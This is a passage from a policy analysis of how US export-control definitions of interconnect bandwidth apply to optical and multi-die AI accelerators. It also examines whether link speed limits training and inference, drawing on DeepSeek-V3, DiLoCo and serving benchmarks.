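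Someone who accepts the die reading could still count the fibres, because data bound for an accelerator in another rack only passes through the optical chiplet and so is arguably not bandwidth "to" that chiplet. But this requires a definition based on the data's destination, while the rule refers to inputs and outputs. The two approaches also give different results for a fibre that leaves the package, goes through an external optical switch and returns to another die in the same package, which counts by port but not by destination.

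It is settled that the link between the compute die and the chiplet does not count under the 2026 wording. That the fibres do count is an interpretation, though a strong one. A drafter could settle it by adding a sentence:

> 'Interconnect bandwidth' includes all data that enters or leaves the package, by electrical, optical or any other means, through any component on the package.

This also avoids having to decide whether an optical module in a socket on the package is part of the package. If it is, the module's fibres count, and if not, the electrical lanes in the socket count, which normally carry the same data.

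### Several processors on a photonic interposer

Suppose four compute dies, each with a TPP of 5,000, sit on one photonic interposer. Each die exchanges 6,000 GB/s with the other three through the interposer's waveguides, and the package as a whole exchanges 12,000 GB/s with the outside over fibre. This example leaves out PCI Express.

The 2026 exclusion applies to the waveguides between the dies as it would to copper wires. The table compares this package with the same four dies in separate packages, keeping every link at the same speed.

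| Arrangement | TPP per package | Interconnect bandwidth per package, GB/s | Sum over all packages, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dies in one package | 20,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| One die in each of four packages | 5,000 | 9,000 | 36,000 |

Putting the dies together removes 24,000 GB/s from the total, but part of that was double counting, because each link between two packages counts toward both packages' figures.

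The package's TPP, by contrast, rises to 20,000. That is close to the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review, so a fifth die would make the package ineligible. The regulations also require licence applicants to add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in an export item, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes customs rules. DRAM bandwidth adds up as well, and two stacks of HBM3 per die would give the package about 6,550 GB/s, just over the 6,500 GB/s ceiling.

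These two ceilings limit how much computing a manufacturer can join through links that do not count, so the exclusion is reasonable policy. Officials do lose some information. A second package with the same dies, memory, fibres and power consumption, but only 500 GB/s between each die and its neighbours, would have identical figures in all five fields. Its four dies would work much more slowly on any task that requires them to exchange a lot of data.

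The exclusion depends on the applicant having counted the other dies' computing speed and memory, but the definition doesn't make this a condition. A drafter could do so by borrowing the structure of note 1.a, which excludes remote DRAM only if the applicant has counted it elsewhere:

> 'Interconnect bandwidth' does not include bandwidth to another IC on the same package if the reported TPP and 'total DRAM bandwidth' include that IC's processing units and memory.

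BIS could separately ask for the bandwidth between processors in the package, for information only. It also needs to define "package", because the January 2026 rule does not, and interposers make large assemblies easier to build. It could limit the term to components that the manufacturer has permanently joined on one substrate, and expressly exclude circuit boards.

### Memory at the far end of a fibre

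Optical links also let a processor use DRAM in another box. Suppose a package has 6,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth, 128 GB/s of PCI Express bandwidth, and an optical chiplet that exchanges 2,000 GB/s with a shelf of ordinary DRAM several metres away.

Under the package reading, the fibres are among the package's inputs and outputs, so their bandwidth counts as interconnect bandwidth and Note 1.a excludes it from the DRAM figure. The applicant reports 2,128 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth and 6,000 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, and the chip stays eligible for case-by-case review.

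Under the die reading, the interconnect figure excludes the fibres and falls to 128 GB/s. But note 1.b requires applicants to include any DRAM bandwidth that is not in the interconnect figure, "regardless of wherever those circuits are located and however those circuits are accessed". Total DRAM bandwidth rises to 8,000 GB/s, so the chip is no longer eligible.

Note 1.b also weakens the die reading for an accelerator whose fibres lead only to other accelerators. Those accelerators have their own HBM, and accelerators in a cluster can often read one another's memory directly. An applicant who excluded the earlier example's 4,000 GB/s of fibre bandwidth from the interconnect figure would have to count the bandwidth to that remote HBM in the DRAM figure. If the chip had 4,800 GB/s of its own HBM bandwidth, as an H200 does, the total could reach 8,800 GB/s. As long as BIS applies note 1.b as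 written, an applicant therefore has little to gain from the die reading, unless the chips exchange data without access to each other's memory, for example by sending messages that the receiving processor stores itself.

Under the more literal reading of the 2022 wording, the full 2,000 GB/s counts, as does the full bandwidth of any DRAM behind a controller chip. Under a reading based on the data's final destination, none of the 2,000 GB/s would count.

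BIS could bring remote memory under the 6,500 GB/s ceiling by reversing the order and counting bandwidth to all remote DRAM as memory bandwidth first, but that would be too broad. The MI325X, which BIS named as a chip that qualifies, would exceed the ceiling because it has about 6,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth and roughly 900 GB/s of links to other accelerators. The H200 would remain eligible, at about 5,700 GB/s including its links to other GPUs' memory.

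The distinction that matters is between memory that belongs to another accelerator and memory that exists only to extend this one. The "dominant function" test that BIS already applies to packages containing HBM would work here:

> Applicants must state separately the part of 'interconnect bandwidth' that connects the IC to equipment whose dominant function is to store data.

Officials would then see 6,000 GB/s of local and 2,000 GB/s of remote memory bandwidth. Whether to apply the ceiling to the sum is a policy choice.

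### Capacity that can change after export

The rate of an optical link depends partly on components outside the package, such as replaceable laser modules and detachable fibres. Suppose an optical chiplet has twenty outgoing and twenty incoming fibres, with circuits for sixteen wavelengths on each fibre at 50 Gb/s per wavelength. Suppose also that the compute die can exchange at most 3,000 GB/s with the chiplet, counting both directions.

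| What is installed | Bandwidth over fibre, both directions, GB/s |
|---|---|
| No laser module | 0 |
| Laser with eight wavelengths, half the fibres | 1,000 |
| Laser with eight wavelengths, all the fibres | 2,000 |
| Laser with sixteen wavelengths, all the fibres | 3,000 |

The last row would be 4,000 GB/s if the compute die could supply that much. All four rows describe the same package, and the buyer could move from one to another with a new laser module and some cables.

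The 2022 phrase "programmable to have" clearly includes wavelengths that firmware has switched off and could switch on again. It probably does not cover replacing a laser, which is not programming in the ordinary sense. The note requiring exporters to use the manufacturer's highest claim would cover that case only if the manufacturer advertised the sixteen-wavelength version.

Under the January 2026 rule, applicants must explain changes the manufacturer has already made to the chip's specifications, but not changes a buyer might make later. A laboratory that tests the chip with the eight-wavelength laser will correctly measure 2,000 GB/s. If it tests the package without any laser, it will measure no bandwidth on the fibres, which is accurate for the shipment but of little use to officials assessing the chip.

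The silicon sets an upper limit that a buyer cannot raise without replacing parts of the package. A definition could use that limit:

The transfer rate of an input or output is the highest rate it can reach with any light source, cable, connector or firmware, whether or not the exporter supplies them. This rate excludes channels that the manufacturer has permanently disabled and spare channels that can only replace others.

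The example chip then has 3,000 GB/s over fibre in every configuration. If a package has a socket for optical modules, the socket's electrical lanes determine the maximum bandwidth. A socket with 36 lanes of 200 Gb/s in each direction counts as 1,800 GB/s, even if the manufacturer ships it empty or with a module that uses only 32 lanes.

This wording is harder to verify, because only the design files show how many wavelengths the circuits support. The phrase "any light source" could also produce unrealistic figures based on lasers that do not exist, so a drafter may prefer "any commercially available light source". The figure could then rise as suppliers introduced better lasers.

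The proposed wording would also affect the 50 per cent cap on shipments to China and Macau, because BIS identifies products for the cap partly by interconnect bandwidth. If US customers receive the sixteen-wavelength laser and Chinese customers the eight-wavelength one, the two versions are arguably different products under the current wording, and the cap for the Chinese version would be zero because it has no US sales. Under the proposed wording both versions have the same bandwidth figure, so US sales of the faster version would raise the cap for the slower one. To keep the stricter count without this effect, a drafter would also need to identify products for the cap by laser module.

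### A switch with optics in its package

Broadcom's 51.2 Tb/s co-packaged switch has 12,800 GB/s of bandwidth counting both directions, more than six times the total for Nvidia's B300. Some switches add up numbers passing through them so that the accelerators don't have to. A switch that performed 10 trillion 32-bit operations a second would have a TPP of only 320.

That is far below the computing thresholds in both the 2022 and current versions of 3A090, so neither covers such a chip. An exporter therefore has no reason to apply under the January 2026 policy and never reports an interconnect figure.

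Other entries cover fast links alone. As worded in October 2022, 4A994.j applied to equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 80 megabytes per second, with exceptions for internal wiring, passive equipment and network controllers. Like 3A991.p, it carried only anti-terrorism controls. BIS can therefore write a test for links alone, but the thresholds in these entries are so low that they cover almost any modern data-centre network equipment.

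The transistor rules can also reach a switch, because the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre processor does not depend on what the chip does. A switch die of 800 square millimetres, made in a process that fits 130 million transistors into each square millimetre, has an estimated 104 billion. This is well above the basic limit of 30 billion. It is also above the higher limits for packages without HBM, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set at 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The rule gives no higher limit for 2028, which may be an oversight.)

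The original list of approved designers, whose datasheets rebut the presumption, included Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell and Nvidia but not Ayar Labs or Lightmatter. An optical chiplet made only with older, planar transistors falls outside the presumption, but a driver chip made with a newer process could fall within it.

The switch matters most to someone drafting a limit on links alone. A threshold of 1,100 GB/s with no computing test, like the one Intel reported from its April 2025 letter, would cover Broadcom's switch if it applied to every integrated circuit. If the purpose is to control accelerators, an exemption would fix this:

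> This paragraph does not apply to an IC whose dominant function is to route data between other ICs. An IC that contains both a switch and processing units designed for AI training or inference is not exempt, and all of its external ports count.

The second sentence is for designs that put a switch die in the accelerator's own package. If the compute die exchanges 2,000 GB/s with the switch, and the switch has 12,000 GB/s of external ports, most of the package's bandwidth can only carry traffic between other chips. The 2026 wording, if read as applying to the whole package, counts all 12,000 GB/s. That figure overstates the bandwidth this processor can use but reflects what the package contributes to the network. An applicant could explain the difference in the licence application. If the purpose is to control switches themselves, they need their own entry.

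### Area or edge: density for optical links

A density limit on links would divide bandwidth by an area or a length, and there are several plausible choices when the package contains optics. The table uses the accelerator with one optical chiplet (chip A) and the four-die interposer package (chip B), and excludes PCI Express. Every compute die measures 32 by 25 millimetres. Chip A's package is 60 millimetres square, and its fibres take up 20 millimetres of edge. Chip B's package is 100 millimetres square, and its fibres take up 100 millimetres of edge.

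| Divide the external bandwidth by | Chip A (4,000 GB/s) | Chip B (12,000 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the compute dies | 5.0 GB/s per mm² | 3.75 GB/s per mm² |
| Area of the package | 1.1 GB/s per mm² | 1.2 GB/s per mm² |
| Perimeter of the compute dies | 35 GB/s per mm | 26 GB/s per mm |
| Perimeter of the package | 17 GB/s per mm | 30 GB/s per mm |
| Edge occupied by fibres | 200 GB/s per mm | 120 GB/s per mm |

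Chip A has the higher density on three of the five measures, and chip B on the other two. The existing rules provide precedents for both outcomes. Performance density uses die area, which puts chip A ahead, while the test for HBM uses package area, which puts chip B slightly ahead.

Die area also depends on how the manufacturer divides the circuits among dies. According to the BIS answers from 2023, exporters count the area of every level when logic dies are stacked. If chip A had a second compute die of the same size stacked on the first, its link density by die area would fall from 5.0 to 2.5, with no change to its links or package. Package area is easier to measure, but a manufacturer can enlarge a package at modest cost. Link density by the edge that fibres occupy comes closest to measuring what the optics physically achieve, though it would fall if the manufacturer spaced the same fibres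 further apart.

Optical parts can change performance density too. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 4,000 and 660 square millimetres of applicable die area, for a density of 6.06. This is above the 5.92 threshold in 3A090.a. If the package also holds 40 square millimetres of driver circuits for the optics, made with non-planar transistors, the area becomes 700 and the density 5.71, which puts the chip in 3A090.b. With planar drivers the density would stay at 6.06. Whether a driver chip counts as a "logic die" at all is a matter of interpretation. A narrower definition would remove the question:

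> 'Applicable die area' includes only dies that contain processing units counted in the TPP.

This would also leave out separate cache and input/output dies that count today if they use non-planar transistors. Some existing chips with such dies would then have a higher performance density, so BIS would need to check the thresholds against them before adopting the change.

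## Whether interconnect bandwidth still tracks useful AI computing

Counting a chip's links correctly matters only if slower links reduce the useful work the chip can do. That depends on how much data chips must exchange, which developers partly control.

### When the link is the bottleneck

If an accelerator computes first and then exchanges results with its neighbours, the time for one step is:

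**step time = computing time + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)**

If software overlaps the two, the slower activity sets the pace:

**step time = the larger of computing time and (data sent ÷ bandwidth)**

Both formulas use one-way bandwidth, which over NVLink is 450 GB/s for the H100 and 200 GB/s for the H800. The table gives the step time in milliseconds, assuming each chip needs 10 milliseconds for its arithmetic.

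| Data sent per step | H800, in turn | H100, in turn | H800, overlapped | H100, overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GB | 10.5 | 10.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 GB | 15 | 12.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 GB | 25 | 16.7 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 GB | 60 | 32.2 | 50 | 22.2 |

With full overlap, the slower links don't slow the H800 until it has to send more than 2 GB per step. Between 2 and 4.5 GB, links limit only the H800. Above 4.5 GB they limit both chips, and the H800 takes 2.25 times as long. The same cut in bandwidth can therefore have no effect on the chip's speed or reduce it by more than half. In practice, links become the limit at somewhat smaller volumes than those in the table, because real links fall short of their peak rates and every message has a fixed delay.

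A developer with slow links can send less data or send it while the chips are computing. If a rule slows only some of the links, the developer can also move traffic to the others.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts. Each token (a word or part of a word) goes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. But the experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to be sent to its experts and back.

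*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek adapted the model to the hardware. The company avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices across chips, because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. It sent most of the token traffic while the chips were computing, and it halved the traffic to the experts by sending tokens as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

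Another change reduced the traffic between servers. Each GPU could send 200 GB/s over NVLink inside its server and 50 GB/s to other servers through a network card. The team achieved about 160 GB/s over NVLink and counted on 40 GB/s over the network. They put the 256 experts into eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to use experts from at most four groups. A GPU sends the token across the network once per server, and a GPU in the receiving server passes it on over NVLink. The rule therefore cut the maximum number of network transfers per token from eight to four.

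Four network transfers at 40 GB/s take twice as long as eight NVLink transfers of the same size at 160 GB/s, so the network card was the bottleneck for this traffic even after Nvidia slowed NVLink. An H100 would therefore have done little better. The slower NVLink mattered mainly for methods that DeepSeek gave up, especially tensor parallelism. Zhao and colleagues write that the eight network cards in each server compensated for the slower NVLink, but a typical H100 server also has one such network port per GPU.

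The workarounds had drawbacks. During training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do its arithmetic, handled communication, or about 15 per cent. An H100 would also have needed some of its multiprocessors for this, because data still has to pass between the network and NVLink. DeepSeek also had to write its own communication software, but it published some of the code, including the part for exchanging tokens between experts, so other developers can build on it.

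Links of 400 GB/s were enough to train V3, a strong model, on about 2,000 chips, in under two months according to DeepSeek. Nobody trained V3 on H100s for comparison, so the case doesn't show how much the link limit hindered training. The network design could have supported 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues blame "policy and regulatory constraints" for the much smaller number they installed, which suggests that chip supply held DeepSeek back more than link speed did.

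Limited interconnect bandwidth would probably have hurt a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, more than it hurt V3, because very large dense models usually rely on tensor parallelism. But developers have reasons to choose MoE whatever their interconnect bandwidth. DeepSeek estimates that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. A limit that mostly hurts dense models therefore has little effect on a developer short of chips, who would choose MoE anyway.

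### Training with little communication

DeepSeek reduced the traffic within each step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a different method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, lets groups of chips skip most exchanges.

In ordinary data parallelism, groups of chips average their gradients after every step. Under DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and only then do the groups compare results:

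**shared update = average over all groups of (parameters at the last exchange − the group's parameters now)**

A second optimiser applies this update to the shared model, every group receives the new version, and the cycle repeats. For a model with 10 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, the update is 20 GB. Exchanging it every 30 steps instead of every step reduces the average from 20 GB per step to about 0.7 GB.

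Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how much model quality suffers when exchanges are less frequent. They tuned and trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) compared with ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens, so a positive number is worse.

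| Model parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo's loss penalty shrinks as the models grow, but even small differences in loss take a lot of computing to close. The ordinary runs at 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters differ by 5.4 per cent in loss and by a factor of about 3.4 in computing. At that rate, a loss 1.1 per cent higher is equivalent to ordinary training with about a fifth less computing. With two groups the penalty disappears. Charles and colleagues confirmed this with models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, where DiLoCo beat ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication.

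Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) at Google tested a version in which the groups no longer wait for one another, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Eight groups sent pieces of their models to a central program, which merged whatever had arrived. Using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, they trained a dense model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. An MoE model with 2.8 billion active parameters also came close, at 67.9 on text compared with 68.4.

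The same method combined two generations of Google's TPU chips in one run, although the slowest group of chips was 18 per cent slower than the fastest even before further delays were added on purpose. With a short waiting period for late groups, the mixed system did as well on benchmarks as one in which every group waited for the slowest. This matters for export controls because a buyer who can get only small lots of different chips could pool them.

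*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) further loosens the exchange between groups joined by slow, unreliable connections. The groups mix their parameters only approximately, so their copies of the model never match exactly. The paper reports results that are comparable to DiLoCo's or closely match them, with better tolerance of failed connections.

Training with DiLoCo still requires fast links between chips. In the Google design, each group is a smaller version of an ordinary training cluster, and its chips exchange data at every step. If the model is too large for one chip, they also exchange activations or tokens within every layer. DiLoCo therefore weakens a limit on the network between servers or sites far more than it weakens a limit on NVLink.

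The other reservation is model size. The largest models in these tests had about 10 billion parameters, and V3 has almost four times as many active parameters and 67 times as many in total. Douillard and colleagues argue that the method improves with scale, and the table above supports this up to 10 billion parameters, but that doesn't prove the trend continues to 671 billion.

### Serving large models across a rack

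Inference with an MoE model creates the same token traffic as training it, but with a user waiting for each word. Zhao and colleagues estimated the maximum speed at which a chip cluster could serve V3 if computing took no extra time. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at once. Each token is about 7,000 numbers, sent to nine experts at one byte per number and returned at two bytes per number, for a total of about 6 megabytes per chip and layer.

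They then doubled the transfer time, because two half-batches take turns, and multiplied it by V3's 61 layers. They did this for a network card and for NVLink in Nvidia's GB200 rack. The other two rows apply their formula to the H800 and H100.

| Bandwidth per chip, one direction | Transfer time per layer, microseconds | Time per token, milliseconds | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
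| 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s network card) | 121 | 14.8 | 67 |
| 200 GB/s (H800 NVLink) | 30 | 3.7 | About 270 |
| 450 GB/s (H100 NVLink) | 13 | 1.6 | About 610 |
| 900 GB/s (GB200 NVLink) | 6.7 | 0.8 | About 1,200 |

Zhao and colleagues call the last figure purely theoretical. It also assumes that 256 chips, each holding one expert, can all reach one another at full speed, but NVLink joins only 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack and eight in an H800 or H100 server. Traffic that leaves the server drops to the rate in the first row. In this model, connecting a chip to its neighbours by NVLink at the H800's speed helps more than raising that speed to the H100's.

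Measurements of real systems also suggest this. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compared two systems built from Blackwell GPUs, a 72-GPU rack and a set of servers with eight B200s each. Both ran DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with the same structure as V3, on requests and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. The result depends heavily on how fast each user receives text.

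| Tokens per second for each user | Rack, tokens/s per GPU | Eight-GPU servers, tokens/s per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,778 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

At low speeds, both systems keep their GPUs busy by batching many users. In the middle of the range, the rack does better by spreading the experts over up to 32 GPUs. The servers stay with groups of eight, because a larger group would have to exchange tokens over a network with an eighteenth of the bandwidth. At the highest speeds, both systems use groups of eight, and the rack's advantage disappears.

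The peak ratio of 4.39 is uncertain because the figure at 125 tokens per second per user must be an interpolation. SemiAnalysis lists no rack configuration that runs between 91 and 164. Two measured points give a safer minimum of about 2, since the rack delivered 1,149 tokens per second per GPU at 164 per user, while the servers delivered 577 at a slower 151 per user.

Other benchmarks fit this pattern. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists the company's results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. On DeepSeek R1, they work out to about 6,750 tokens per second per GPU for the GB200 rack and 7,320 for a B200 server. The server's slight lead is what one would expect from a test that lets the operator batch freely.

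SemiAnalysis credits the rack's NVLink with raising peak throughput on Kimi K2.5, another MoE model, from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per GPU by letting the software spread the experts over 16 GPUs.

Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, an analysis of SemiAnalysis data from December 2025, found that all eight-GPU systems hit a "scaling ceiling" with DeepSeek R1 once the work spread beyond one server. It put the rack's lead over AMD's MI355X at up to 28 times, but that gap reflects differences in chips and software as well as interconnect.

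For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports nearly 50 per cent more output per GPU on the rack than on a B200 server. It attributes the gain to disaggregated serving, in which some GPUs process the prompts and others generate the answers. This requires links to pass work between the GPUs, but the B200 server didn't use the technique, so the 50 per cent isn't a measure of link speed.

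The GPUs in both systems in the May 2026 test have the same NVLink bandwidth, 1,800 GB/s counting both directions. Apart from their connections to the host processor, they would have the same interconnect figure in a licence application. The difference of two to four times in the middle of the range comes from how many GPUs those links reach. Huawei took a similar approach with CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 accelerators that each have less than half the GB200's link bandwidth.

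A supporter of a per-chip limit could argue that slower links would also reduce a rack's performance. Under the formula above, the ceiling falls from about 1,200 tokens per second to about 270 at the H800's link speed. But the measured systems run far below these ceilings, and none of the benchmarks tested a rack with slower links, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Reinforcement learning

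Reinforcement learning (RL) has become a larger part of training. In RL, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the scores. Zhao and colleagues point out that producing the attempts is inference, and that its speed is a critical bottleneck in RL. Links therefore matter for RL training much as they do for serving.

Speed per user matters even without users, because the model has to write each attempt from start to finish. An attempt of 20,000 tokens takes more than 13 minutes at 25 tokens per second and under three minutes at 125. A developer can run other attempts in the meantime, but many of them will come from an outdated version of the model.

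RL needs much less bandwidth between groups of chips than within them. The model's attempts at tasks are independent, so the groups that produce them exchange little except new parameters. Sending DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters as 8-bit numbers to a group of 72 GPUs takes about 0.2 seconds through 50 GB/s network cards, if each GPU receives only its share. A developer could run RL on scattered groups of chips as long as each group can serve the model well.

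Direct measurements of how interconnect bandwidth affects AI performance are scarce. MLPerf's training benchmark now includes reinforcement learning, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that only Nvidia had a result on every test in the November round. These results compare complete systems, so they can't separate the effect of interconnect from that of newer processors.

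### Inference and the H20

Memory can be a tighter limit than either arithmetic or links. To write one more token, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results for the conversation so far. It does only a little arithmetic with each number it reads. This adds a third term to the model:

**step time = the largest of computing time, (data read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (data sent ÷ link bandwidth)**

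Zhao and colleagues report that the cache takes up 516 KB per token of context in Llama 3.1 405B, 328 KB in Qwen 2.5 72B (a dense Chinese model), and 70 KB in DeepSeek-V3, which compresses the cache. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the Qwen model would have to read about 33 GB of cache for every new token.

Nvidia's H20 is unusually well suited to inference. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress argued that Washington should stop its export because it was 20 per cent faster at inference than the banned H100. The institute wrote that inference had become central to developing models because developers use it to generate training data and run reinforcement learning. It proposed either adding memory bandwidth to the control parameters or restricting every data-centre chip packaged with types of high-bandwidth memory that are already controlled when sold separately.

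A SemiAnalysis article of November 2023 said the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models, which nearly matches the H20's 19 per cent lead in memory bandwidth. The claim therefore holds when memory bandwidth limits speed. When the chip reads a prompt, it can process many tokens at once, so arithmetic limits speed instead. The H100 is 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic, with about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second compared with 148 trillion.

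Which chip performs better depends on the mix of workloads. One example is a single user with a short context running a 72-billion-parameter model, whose parameters occupy 36 GB when stored as 4-bit numbers.

| Task | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read 1,000 tokens of prompt | 0.97 s | 0.15 s |
| Write 1,000 tokens of answer | 9.0 s | 10.7 s |

At peak rates, the H20 outperforms the H100 only if the prompt is shorter than about 2,100 tokens for every 1,000 tokens of answer. In real services, operators batch many users together, so one reading of the parameters serves all of them, which favours the H100. They also keep the cache from earlier turns of a conversation, so the chip doesn't have to process the old text again, which favours the H20.

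The second effect has grown. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents working on long, multi-turn tasks now dominate inference traffic. More than 95 per cent of the context in its benchmark comes from the cache. IFP's case for controlling memory bandwidth is therefore stronger now than in 2025, even though IFP's headline figure covers only part of the work.

The H20 is a weak chip for training. IFP calculated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s, the number at which a cluster counts as a supercomputer under US rules. The same number of H100s, running at the same efficiency, would have needed two and a half to six weeks. Yet a threshold on NVLink bandwidth alone would treat the two chips as equals, although the H100 is nearly seven times as fast at training and the H20 is somewhat faster at generating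 text.

### Bandwidth per unit of computing speed

A drafter might try to fix this by relating link bandwidth to computing speed. The table shows each chip's bandwidth to other accelerators, counting both directions, divided by its TPP. The last column restates this balance as the number of 16-bit operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to send one byte.

| Accelerator | Links, GB/s | TPP | GB/s per 1,000 TPP | Operations per byte sent |
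|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 600 | 4,992 | 120 | 1,040 |
| Nvidia A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 80 | 1,560 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 900 | 15,800 | 57 | 2,190 |
| Nvidia H800 | 400 | 15,800 | 25 | 4,940 |
| Nvidia H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 380 | 330 |
| AMD MI325X | About 900 | 20,900 | 43 | 2,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 784 | 12,500 | 63 | 1,990 |
| Nvidia GPU in a GB200 rack (2024) | 1,800 | 40,000 | 45 | 2,780 |

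From the A100 to the GB200, Nvidia tripled link bandwidth while TPP rose eightfold, so bandwidth per 1,000 TPP fell from 120 GB/s to 45 GB/s. The B300 has the same links as the GB200 but a TPP of about 60,000, which lowers the ratio to about 30 GB/s. That is close to the ratio for the H800, whose links Nvidia slowed on purpose. But the B300's higher TPP comes mostly from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for inference. Relative to 16-bit computing speed, the B300 still has much more bandwidth than the H800.

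The ratio is a poor basis for a control, whether as a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling would catch the H20 first and let the H800 through, although DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s. The ratio does help show whether a manufacturer has cut the links of an existing design, since the ratios of the A800 and H800 are noticeably lower than those of the chips they were based on. A fixed threshold in GB/s can become outdated. The 600 GB/s that BIS chose in 2022 matched the best chip then on sale, but every current accelerator in the table exceeds it, whatever its computing speed.

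### Which specification predicts speed best

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens.

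The GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack, the Blackwell successor to the GB200, scores eight times as high as an H200 on this index, and no single specification accounts for the difference.

| Specification | H200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | About 60,000 | 3.8 |
| NVLink bandwidth, GB/s | 900 | 1,800 | 2 |
| HBM bandwidth, GB/s | 4,800 | About 8,000 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity, GB | 141 | 288 | 2 |
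| GPUs that NVLink joins | 8 | 72 | 9 |

The number of GPUs comes closest to eight, but with two chips and five specifications that could be a coincidence. The index combines several gains, and published totals don't show how much each contributes. But the gap between the index and plain computing speed is large. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that worldwide capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73 per cent of that capacity but only half of the peak computing, according to ixbt.com.

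In the only reported check of the index's predictions, Epoch ran the test on Kimi K3, a large open MoE model, and a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. If the index overestimates every chip by the same factor, comparisons between chips still hold, but one test on one chip can't establish that it does.

Nvidia itself claims an even larger gain, with a GB300 rack supporting up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It attributes this to several factors, including the 72-GPU NVLink network, new number formats, and software that runs communication and arithmetic at the same time.

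Another SemiAnalysis test found a large difference in output per dollar between two racks with the same interconnect bandwidth. The GB200 and GB300 racks both give each GPU 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, but the GB300 has 50% more memory. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300 delivered up to 2.31 times the output per dollar at medium speeds, which SemiAnalysis attributes to the extra memory allowing a wider arrangement of the chips.

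None of this work tests link bandwidth by itself. The closest is the comparison of B200 servers with the GB200 rack, which varies how many chips the links connect rather than how fast the links are. For training, comparing the H800 with the H100 could have isolated bandwidth, but no one has published matching runs on both chips. A regulator could cheaply commission a test of how a given threshold affects developers, because an ordinary H100 server can run with fewer active NVLink connections.

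### Workloads for which the figure works

The value of a per-chip link limit depends on what the buyer wants to do.

| Workload | What usually holds it back | Effect of cutting links from 900 to 400 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large dense model with tensor parallelism | Links inside the server | Large, up to 2.25 times slower in the simple model |
| Training an MoE model across many servers | Network between servers | Small, as with DeepSeek-V3 |
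| Training in separate groups that seldom synchronise | Whatever limits each group | None between groups |
| Serving an MoE model at medium to high speed per user, including for RL | Number of chips on fast links | Probably noticeable, but unmeasured |
| Serving many users slowly in large batches | Arithmetic and memory | Small |
| Running a model that fits on one chip | Memory bandwidth, or arithmetic for long prompts | None |

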